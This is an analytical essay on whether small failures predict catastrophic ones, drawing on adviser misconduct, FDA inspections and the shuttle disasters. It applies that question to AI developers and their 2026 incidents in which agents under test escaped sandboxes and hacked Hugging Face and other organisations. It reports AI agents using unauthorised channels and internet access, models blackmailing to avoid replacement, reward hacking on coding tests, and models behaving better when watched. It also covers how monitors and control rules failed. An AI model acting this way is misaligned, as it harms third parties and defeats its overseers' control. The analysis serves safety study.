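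### Repeat offenders and factory inspections

The evidence that past failures predict future ones is much stronger for financial advisers. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the records of about 1.2 million advisers registered in the United States from 2005 to 2015. They counted only six of the regulator's 23 types of disclosure as misconduct, including criminal offences, regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. This held even when they were compared with colleagues at the same firm, location and time.

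Five times the average risk can still be fairly small. The paper's figures for different groups of counties suggest that about 1% of advisers commit misconduct in a given year, so a past offender has roughly a 5% chance of doing so and will probably get through the year without a new offence. A customer should still choose somebody else, because that is easy when there are many advisers. It is much harder to avoid one of the few companies able to build frontier AI.

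The researchers also found large and lasting differences between firms. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Where a firm's executives and officers had records, its advisers were more than twice as likely to commit misconduct. This result comes closer than any other in these studies to supporting Kaymakci's assumption that a company's failures stem from how its leaders run it. But the study used past misconduct to predict more misconduct of the same general kind, and the median settlement was $40,000, so it does not show that small offences lead to ruinous ones.

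It is also unclear why offenders offend again. Good Authority's *This is how unethical financial advisers can get away with it* suggests that they may be innately more dishonest, or that they may have less reason to behave once they have lost their good name. If the loss of reputation is the cause, publicly calling a company unfit could make it behave worse, unless someone also had the power to stop it.

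*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examines a more serious outcome, medical device recalls, and a different sort of warning, an inspector's judgment of how a factory works. The inspections were by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Today's Medical Developments, the data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants between 2000 and 2006. The researchers used recalls as the outcome because they are harder to manipulate than a count of violations. That count might fall because the plant has improved or because the inspector has become complacent.

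The researchers estimated how much a bad inspection raised a plant's later recall rate, using a statistical model that allows for several recalls per plant. Inspection results predicted recalls reliably, but only if the inspector had never visited the plant before, according to *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, an article in The Conversation co-written by one of the researchers. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the recall rate rose by 57% after the same investigator's third audit. *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, a 2017 press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, says that rotating inspectors could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%. This estimate comes from past data, since the FDA had not tested rotation in an experiment.

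So people who look inside an organisation can find signs of trouble months or years before its customers would, provided they aren't too familiar with it. METR has examined several OpenAI models in succession, but nobody has tested whether such familiarity affects AI evaluators in the same way.

### The space shuttle

In both space shuttle disasters, people had tolerated small failures before the large one. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that gas had partly eroded one, and they found more eroded rings after later flights. Each time they studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly again. On 28 January 1986, after a very cold night, a joint failed and Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. The evening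 before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching in such cold, but their managers overruled them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. A part behaves in a way that its design does not allow, nothing terrible happens, and people gradually come to see the fault as normal. Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and that each decision looked reasonable given the one before. She rejected the popular story that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. If she is right, an outsider looking for wrongdoing could easily have missed the problem.

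NASA later did something similar with the insulating foam on the shuttle's fuel tank. Its specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris, but pieces of foam came off on most flights and damaged the heat-resistant tiles, and managers came to regard this as a maintenance matter. In January 2003 a large piece hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard. The board that investigated the accident found similarities to Challenger and blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam.

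A run of successful flights could not have shown that the O-rings were safe enough. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. Even if every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had about a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, compared NASA's reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. He also scorned officials' claim of a safety factor of three, which they based on a ring having eroded only a third of the way through, because the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

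But both investigations began with a disaster and worked backwards. Every large engineering organisation has many known faults, and most of them never kill anyone. Even foam loss was a poor predictor of which flight would end in disaster, because it happened on most flights and NASA lost only two shuttles in 135 flights. How NASA treated the faults was more revealing. It repeatedly failed to meet its written standard, and it changed its view of what was acceptable instead of fixing the hardware.

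### Learning from failures and near misses

A failure can also make a company safer. Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much an organisation learned depended on its previous experience and on the size of the failure.

A failed launch can reveal that a company is unfit, but it can also prompt the company to improve, which complicates the earlier calculations. With the illustrative numbers, a failed launch raised the estimated probability of unfitness from 50% to 60%. If one in six of the unfit companies that fail then become fit, the estimate returns to 50%, and the failure should not change how much we trust the company now. A critic who relies on an old failure is assuming that the company did not learn much from it.

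Rocket companies were well placed to learn from failure, because an exploding rocket is expensive and hard to overlook. Near misses, in which only luck prevents a disaster, are easier to ignore. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, although the lucky manager had made the same decisions as the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses felt safer and made riskier choices.

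If a system survives a fault, that is some evidence that it can tolerate the fault, so feeling slightly safer can be reasonable. The mistake is to take so much comfort from survival that the fault no longer seems to matter. The Baker Panel similarly warned that people "can forget to be afraid" after years without a process accident.

OpenAI's hurried week of safety tests before the first GPT-4o launch may have been a near miss of this sort, because OpenAI would have rushed just as much if the model had been dangerous. The company later reportedly cut the time for safety testing, as we would expect if the harmless result had reassured it, although the faster tests may also have been better.

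### Do the two failures share a process?

Small failures may predict large ones mainly when both arise from the same process, which would explain much of this evidence. The table compares the studies on whether the small and large failures shared a process.

| Earlier sign | Later or related outcome | Same process? | Did the sign predict the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injuries at construction firms | Deaths | Mostly not | No link found |
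| Recordable injuries at construction firms | Later injuries | Yes | Only with at least 100 months of data |
| Falling injury rates at BP | Explosion at Texas City | No | No; BP found them falsely reassuring |
| Excellent heart attack care | Excellent heart failure care | Largely | Strongly |
| Excellent heart attack care | Excellent pneumonia care | Partly | Slightly better than chance |
| An adviser's past misconduct | New misconduct | Yes | Five times the average risk |
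| Bad inspection of a device plant | Recalls | Yes | Yes, if the inspector was new to the plant |
| Tolerated faults on the shuttle | Loss of the shuttle | Yes | Clear in hindsight; most such flights returned safely |

A shared process explains the evidence quite well, but it is not enough for one failure to predict another. A firm's injuries this year barely predict its injuries next year, even though both come from the same work, because there are too few injuries to separate safe firms from lucky ones. A shared process isn't strictly necessary either, at least in a narrow sense. English hospitals that did badly with one group of patients tended to do badly with very different groups, so something broader must link those results. In a company, the obvious candidate is its leadership.

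This explanation also risks circular reasoning. Once the results are in, it is easy to decide that heart attacks and heart failure share a process and that pneumonia does not. Someone guessing beforehand might have grouped all three because they depend on the same hospital managers and many of the same nurses. To apply the explanation fairly to AI developers, we have to say in advance which failures count. Overruled warnings, skipped safety tests, altered standards and unreliable monitoring would count, unlike misjudging what customers like, because they would all be part of how a developer might lose control of a dangerous system.

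A company's response to failure may predict more than the failure itself. BP didn't fully apply the lessons of its earlier accidents at Grangemouth, and NASA didn't fully apply those of the Challenger disaster. Egan and colleagues found that advisory firms that hire more people with records of misconduct are also less likely to dismiss advisers for new misconduct. In the Beijing data, hospitals with more complications tended to have a lower rate of "failure to rescue", which is death among patients who develop complications (the correlation was −0.50). Perhaps those hospitals responded better when something went wrong, or perhaps they simply recorded more complications that were too minor to cause death.

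None of these studies directly compares how well small failures and the responses to them predict large failures. The accounts of BP and NASA are also prone to hindsight bias, because investigators rarely write long reports on organizations that responded badly but had no disaster afterward. The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that a shared process matters.

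### How closely do AI developers resemble these cases?

Of these organisations, NASA in the shuttle years is probably the most similar to an AI developer. It was flying an experimental machine that its engineers did not fully understand, on a tight schedule and with few flights to learn from. OpenAI's handling of sycophancy partly resembles normalised deviance, because after the April 2025 update failed, the company went back to a version that still broke its own rule against flattery. But OpenAI later reduced the fault in GPT-5, whereas NASA's shuttles were still shedding foam when Columbia launched. Grok fits the pattern less well, because xAI never treated the antisemitic posts as acceptable. xAI promised a remedy that did not work, which is more like BP's repeated audit findings.

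Refinery engineers know that corrosion and excess pressure lead to explosions, so they know which small faults to worry about. Nobody understands as well how an AI company would lose control of a highly capable system, so it is often a guess whether a minor fault, such as a model sometimes detecting that it is being tested, is part of a process that could end in catastrophe.

Developers also have very short records. The injury rate needed at least 100 months of data, more than eight years, to become useful, but OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Developers replace their models every few months and also rewrite their safety rules, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, so much of the record concerns products and procedures that no longer exist. Leadership habits probably last longer, which is another reason to give them more weight than technical faults.

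Unlike an O-ring, a capable AI system might behave better when engineers are watching it. A developer could therefore have a series of near misses without knowing about them, which makes a clean record less reassuring in AI than in any of the other industries.

Safety researchers have started to look for measures that don't depend on waiting for accidents. In *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) propose checking whether workers have adequate protection against the hazards with enough energy to kill them. The profession was still debating how to move past injury rates in March 2026, and a podcast episode from the American Society of Safety Professionals that month, *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (ASSP, 2026), recommended these assessments. The equivalent for an AI developer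 would be to check whether its containment, monitoring and protection of model weights work on an ordinary day. Customers can't see any of that at a product launch, whether the launch goes well or badly.

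## Is the company at fault, or the technology and the competition?

If an inspection found that a developer's monitoring or containment did not work, we would still need to know why before calling the company unfit. Its managers might be careless, but it could also be that nobody knows how to make such controls reliable, or that every developer is too rushed to build them properly.

John Pressman, who writes about AI, raised this question in 2025, after OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Pressman complained that neither company had published enough for outsiders to work out what had gone wrong. He wrote that the companies "could be idiots", or they might have taken all reasonable steps, which he labelled "bad news".

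It would be better if the failure came from carelessness, because the company could then copy a better-run one, or customers and governments could switch to that one. If careful companies have the same failures, nobody knows how to prevent them and there is no company to copy. Pressman thought that, for the moment, this ignorance was a bigger problem than the misbehaviour itself.

### What each explanation predicts

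| Main cause | A well-run rival | The same company without rivals | As models become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company is careless | Mostly avoids such failures | Fails about as often | Depends on whether the company improves |
| Nobody can control the technology | Fails too | Still fails | Failures become more serious unless the science catches up |
| Competition forces haste | Cuts corners too | Takes more care | Companies cut more corners, because winning is worth more |

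A similar failure at a well-run rival should therefore make us blame the first company less. Suppose carelessness at the first company, the technology and competition each start with a one-in-three chance of being the main cause of its failure. Suppose also that the rival has a 30% chance of failing in a similar way if the main cause is carelessness at the first company, 90% if it is the technology and 80% if it is competition. Once the rival fails, the probabilities become 15% for carelessness, 45% for the technology and 40% for competition.

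Carelessness by the company is now a much less likely explanation, but we have learned almost nothing about whether the technology or the competition is the cause. To tell those two apart, we would have to observe a developer with no rivals, and every company building frontier AI has rivals.

One failure can also be due to the company, the technology and the competition at once. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI lacked a test for flattery like the one Anthropic had built in 2022, so OpenAI could have done better. But any developer that trains a model on what users like will have trouble with flattery. OpenAI was also swayed by figures on returning users, which matter more when those users can easily switch to a competitor.

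### Can anyone control these models?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that the technology was to blame. OpenAI had worked hard to stop the chatbot from giving offensive or dangerous answers, and it had some of the best researchers in the field. Users still got such answers by asking in a silly voice or by writing the request in base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. OpenAI's failure was much better evidence that nobody could make such restrictions hold than a failure by a less capable or less determined company would have been.

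OpenAI's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Alexander's first complaint was that this reduces bad answers without eliminating them. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had used the method to train a story-writing model to avoid violence. The researchers had to find about 6,000 bad responses to halve their rate, and clever users could still get round the training. Redwood had no product to sell, so it is hard to blame competition for that result.

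The behaviours people reward in a chatbot can also conflict. If they penalise unhelpful answers, it may make something up, and if they penalise false answers, it may say something offensive. More than two years later, the rewards in the GPT-4o update conflicted in roughly this way.

Alexander also worried that a clever enough model could behave well while its developers were watching and stop when they weren't. He expected OpenAI to solve its immediate publicity problem by collecting bad answers and training against them. He thought this could keep working until the company built a system where a single failure would be disastrous.

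The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, brought the argument up to date in a 2026 memo. According to MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, developers grow modern models through automated training instead of designing them. Engineers who find a fault can therefore seldom trace its cause, and they patch the symptom by trial and error. The memo adds that every model so far has had jailbreaks, which people often discover within hours of a release. It also cites experiments in which models from all the developers involved sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. (The scenarios were artificial.)

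These examples show that every developer has had failures, but some may have had many more than others, and MIRI does not compare their rates. MIRI also counts Grok's antisemitic posts as evidence about the technology, although the review xAI had promised for changes to Grok's instructions failed too.

Control has also improved on some narrow tasks. GPT-5's safeguards refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tests, which nobody would have expected of ChatGPT in 2022. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic say stronger models also follow their users' intentions better most of the time, though their lapses can do more harm. Alexander and MIRI could accept all of that, but they disagree with the optimists about whether control will improve as fast as the damage from one lapse grows.

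Some of the people responsible for this work share MIRI's view of the science. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). This is almost exactly Pressman's bad news. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks said that researchers only had methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)).

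All three know the work first-hand. But a developer has a reason to favor the technical explanation, because its failures look less like its own fault if nobody can control these systems.

### What competition does to a careful company

Julie Guirado, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology, blames competition. In an essay for Persuasion (2026), she argues that the main problem is "a broken incentive structure" and that bad actors and rogue chief executives matter less. She thinks developers are behaving rationally in a system that rewards progress now and leaves the consequences for later, and that each reasons that if it doesn't build the technology, someone else will.

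Guirado's main example only partly supports her argument. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected companies access so they could fix the flaws. Guirado objects that Anthropic made all of these decisions alone, and notes that unauthorised users got into the model anyway. But a company that cared only about beating its rivals would have put Mythos on sale.

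Jacob Coxon described the same pressure from inside. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake for civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. He called going along with this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

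So Coxon blames something like carelessness at OpenAI and competition at Anthropic. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and was not cutting corners at the time, according to Gonzales (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* summarises his complaint as that the safety work is real but inadequate to the pressure it operates under. His statement therefore supports the competitive explanation less strongly than the headlines suggested, because he expects competition to make a careful company take greater risks but doesn't claim to have seen this happen at Anthropic.

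Coxon probably didn't resign for money, because he left two months before his equity would have vested (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). But pretraining researchers don't usually decide on releases or safeguards, so he may have known more about the mood at both companies than about how their leaders made particular decisions.

Writing in the Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa drew from his account the general point that each company can regard itself as responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible. Suppose, for illustration, that company A thinks a highly capable system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if A built it first, and a 20% chance if its rival B did. By A's estimate, the risk is 20% if A drops out and 15% if it stays in with an even chance of winning, so A concludes that it should stay. B makes the same calculation with the names reversed, though they can't both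 be right about which of them is more careful.

A has also assumed that its own presence doesn't make anybody hurry. If competition raises the two risks to 18% and 28%, the average is 23%, and A has made the world more dangerous by staying in. An agreement to slow down that cut both risks to 5% would be better than any of these outcomes, but neither company can make one alone.

There is some evidence that competition is at fault. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds, and some of them cited what competitors might do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Their models were becoming more dangerous at the time, and a careful company with no rivals would presumably have tightened its rules. But Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training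 while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorisation, so companies can still choose caution despite competitive pressure.

### Do better-run companies do better?

The same index allows a rough test of whether particular companies are at fault. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed (eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*). All nine companies face competition and use broadly similar technology, so neither easily explains such a large gap. For example, the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, which a company can set up without any scientific breakthrough.

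The grades for "existential safety", which covers preparations against extreme outcomes such as losing control of an AI system, were much closer together. No company got higher than a C−, and most got a D or lower. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-ranked companies overall, both got a D+, according to Gonzales. Good management seems to help with disclosure and testing, but it hasn't yet produced a convincing plan for controlling superintelligence.

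This comparison is weak evidence. The reviewers graded policies, research and disclosures, and did not measure how often any company's models escaped control. A reviewer who already believed that nobody can control superintelligence would give every company a low mark. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern.

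That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). These two companies have the best safety grades, and their failures were similar, so carelessness at one of them cannot fully explain what happened.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

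Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, blame both the technology and the companies. In *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no team using anything like modern methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe. They think that even if some team could, an AI company would almost certainly fail, given the competence and seriousness they see today.

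Readers who accept the technical claim don't need the claim about fumbling. That claim is for readers who think the technical problem can be solved, because they still have to name a company that would solve it without a fatal mistake. A company's launches are relevant only to the claim about fumbling, because the technical claim depends on how training works.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a company that botches a chatbot launch could still build something dangerous, because cutting corners often helps companies compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down a flaw in the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Both companies are still giants. In AI, xAI won a contract with the US Department of Defense in the same month that its chatbot, Grok, was praising Hitler.

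Two large companies that survived scandals don't show that companies that cut corners usually prosper, and Boeing is a doubtful example. It delivered more airliners than Airbus in 2018 but fewer in each of the next seven years. OpenAI is a better example for answering readers who hope that careless companies will fall behind. Thirteen months after its chaotic launch of GPT-5, it released the far more capable GPT-6 Astra, so its problems with launching products did not stop it from building more powerful ones.

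Yudkowsky and Soares also think people are too kind to Anthropic because they are "grading on a curve". They argue that in an ordinary industry, nobody would praise the restraint of a company that knowingly endangered billions of lives, even if its competitors were worse.

### Unfit compared with whom?

The complaint about the curve depends on a distinction between two senses of "unfit". A company is unfit in the comparative sense if somebody else would do the job better, and in the absolute sense if it falls short of what the job requires, however badly everyone else would do. Kaymakci's question about OpenAI could mean either, and the answer depends on why the launch went wrong.

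If OpenAI is unusually careless, it is unfit compared with a better-run rival, which suggests that the rival should build highly capable systems instead. Launch records help with this comparison because they differ between companies.

If nobody can control such systems, every company is unfit in the absolute sense, and so is any government project that uses the same methods. The only better option would then be for nobody to build the system, at least until the science improves. A company's launch record would add almost no evidence about whether it is fit.

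If competition is to blame, a company might be unfit only while it has rivals. That seems to favour a single project without rivals, perhaps under a government, but governments race too. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on the day Coxon resigned that "we can't pause" because China would not. NASA, a government agency, had no commercial rival to the shuttle for most of the years before Challenger, and it still flew the shuttle with faults it had learned to tolerate. A government project would also need to solve the same technical problem.

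Coxon concluded that no company could currently be trusted to develop AI that does a broad range of tasks better than people. As a first step, he suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI agree to limit the use of AI to improve itself. He thought that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He did not propose handing the work to a different developer.

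### Going ahead anyway

A company can't escape blame just by showing that the task is beyond everyone. A surgeon who attempts an operation that nobody can perform is no less skilled than other surgeons, but we can still blame the surgeon for operating. The computer scientist Cal Newport wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found the replies to Coxon from people still at Anthropic more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Hubinger had written that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%.

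Hubinger was giving a warning, so the word "threatened" is unfair to him. His figure is a personal estimate, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. But a company whose senior staff believe the risk is close to his estimate has to justify carrying on, and it can't claim that it didn't know.

The best defence is that others will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful company may reduce the danger by getting there first. As Company A's calculation shows, this holds only if A is right that it is the more careful developer and its presence does not make the others hurry. Coxon thought that trying to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence" that no better course was available. A developer is badly placed to judge this for itself because it has a financial interest in the answer. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing a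 stock-market listing at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. Nobody has asked the public for consent either, though a surgeon would need a patient's consent even for a life-saving operation.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that if a company really believes competitors are forcing it to race, it should be begging world leaders to end the race. By September 2026 some developers were doing something close to that. Pachocki favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules, and Anthropic had called for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate.

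Companies may ask for one thing in public while their lobbyists work for another. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. A rule that binds a company and all its competitors equally would not make it fall behind them, so the company cannot use competition as an excuse for opposing the rule, though it may have honest objections if the law is badly drafted.

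## What happened when the same developers ran more capable systems?

If Kaymakci is right that the trouble at the GPT-5 launch came from the way OpenAI was run, we would expect similar trouble once the company ran more dangerous systems. Such trouble appeared within a year. OpenAI and its competitors were testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and in the summer of 2026 several developers admitted that agents under test had broken into other people's computer systems.

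These incidents only partly test the argument, because the developers could still switch the agents off. Nobody has yet seen how a company behaves when it can't undo its mistake. But staff did have to notice that a powerful system was doing something it shouldn't and decide whether to stop it, which is the situation that matters most for control.

According to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, some Anthropic researchers at first took OpenAI's failure as proof that their own approach was safer. Before the end of July, Anthropic had to disclose break-ins by its own agents.

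### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. It reported the attack to law enforcement and published a notice on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to itself on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and publicly admitted responsibility the next day.

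Disclosure came quickly, one day after discovery, but OpenAI had received warnings for almost two months, as it acknowledged on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorised channel and agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the same kind of activity. The on-call staff investigated and decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

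A third chance came on 4 July, when the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, repaired and rebuilt the service, and restarted the evaluations. At least two groups of staff had already found the agents' channel, but the leaders of the response did not know about it or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI did not begin to stop the tests until 19 July, after another alert. That was 22 days after the on-call staff had let them continue.

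OpenAI also had automated monitors that would probably have caught the problem. They read the reasoning that models write down as they work, and OpenAI ran them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. When OpenAI later tried its current monitors on the records, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

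Some safeguards were relaxed so that the tests could show what the models could do at full strength. OpenAI uses the results to decide what protection a model needs before release. But a monitor that only observes a model doesn't weaken it, so this doesn't explain why the monitor was missing.

OpenAI's customer products had much better protection than its internal systems. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. The public record of ChatGPT launches therefore covered the better-protected part of the company's work. METR had warned in 2025 that the most serious risks could come from internal use. The attack was an example of this, since OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible.

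### Did OpenAI repeat its mistake of 2025?

The closest parallel in OpenAI's launch record is its decision to release the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. In both cases, people inside OpenAI noticed early signs of trouble, but the work went ahead. This supports Kaymakci's assumption that a company will fail with a dangerous system in the same ways it fails with a consumer product.

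The two failures differ, though. In April 2025 the company had the testers' reports but chose to trust its usage figures. In July 2026 the leaders dealing with the outage apparently never heard what their colleagues had seen. The first was a failure of judgment and the second mostly one of communication, which is easier to fix with clear rules. The decision of 27 June was more like the April 2025 failure, but the on-call staff made it, and nobody has suggested that anyone pressed them to protect a launch date.

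Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Outsiders don't know how often such alerts turn out to be harmless, just as they don't know how often OpenAI's testers feel uneasy, so letting one evaluation continue may have been an ordinary decision. It is harder to excuse having nobody whose job was to connect three signs of the same problem within six weeks.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let qualitative warnings block a launch. That would not have helped here, because no launch was involved. The company had fixed the process that had publicly embarrassed it, but the next serious failure happened in a different process.

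### What OpenAI told outsiders

OpenAI's account became fuller over five weeks. On 21 July it blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a pre-release model that it called "even more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It then added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and by 26 August it attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that revisions like these are not a failure of public reporting if the company dates and explains them. That seems right, since a company that waits until it is certain will disclose much later.

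OpenAI was candid about most of the unflattering facts in the August documents, but its wording varied. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the blog post published the same day that they "should have".

OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two from METR and one from Redwood Research, report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They said that, apart from what they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

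But OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That week covers the attack but not the observation in late May, the alert of 27 June or the decision to restart the tests after the outage. The investigators could describe in detail how the agents behaved, but they were not asked to examine how the staff behaved. A judgment of fitness depends on the staff's conduct, and the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of that.

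One reader who commented on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticized OpenAI for setting very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent inquiry. The reader wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. OpenAI still allowed more than it had to, and it published the earlier warnings itself.

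OpenAI also introduced rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert of 27 June had been classed as this severe, the rule would probably have stopped the tests two weeks before the attack. OpenAI now also requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation that involves tool use.

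### OpenAI's other cases

The new rules did not immediately make OpenAI quicker to tell the people affected. In June its agents had accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not report it to Australia until 10 September, a delay of at least ten days and possibly forty. It may have spent some of that time establishing what had happened. But OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and by August it had good reason to expect that a government would want to know.

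Hindustan Times reported that on 11 September a coalition of AI researchers claimed to have found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible for a cyberattack in May on a popular software service. If they are right, this was the second time outsiders had disclosed an attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI responded faster to an incident later that month. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an agent in a training run reached an outside service without permission on 20 September. OpenAI stopped the run and had published an account by 25 September. The faster response is some evidence that the changes had started to work, although reporters and regulators were watching closely by then.

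### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the tests went back to April. Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had meant to keep the test systems off the internet but connected them by mistake. In the second week of September, Anthropic reported another case, which it had either not found or not made public before.

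Anthropic disclosed these break-ins up to four months after the first one, while OpenAI took eight weeks from its first internal warning to admit what had happened with Hugging Face. The comparison may be unfair to Anthropic, because its delay is counted from the first break-in and the public reports don't establish when its staff found out. But taking weeks or months to notice that its agents had attacked real companies would also be a weakness. According to Hindustan Times, the companies had missed all the incidents that came to light that summer.

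There is no known evidence that anyone at Anthropic saw a warning and let the tests continue. This is the main difference from OpenAI's case, and it counts slightly in Anthropic's favour. OpenAI's warnings became public because, under intense pressure, it published a long report on its own failures. An equally detailed history of Anthropic's tests might contain similar warnings.

Less is known about Meta and Google. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. It is unclear who noticed the hacking or how long Meta took to disclose it.

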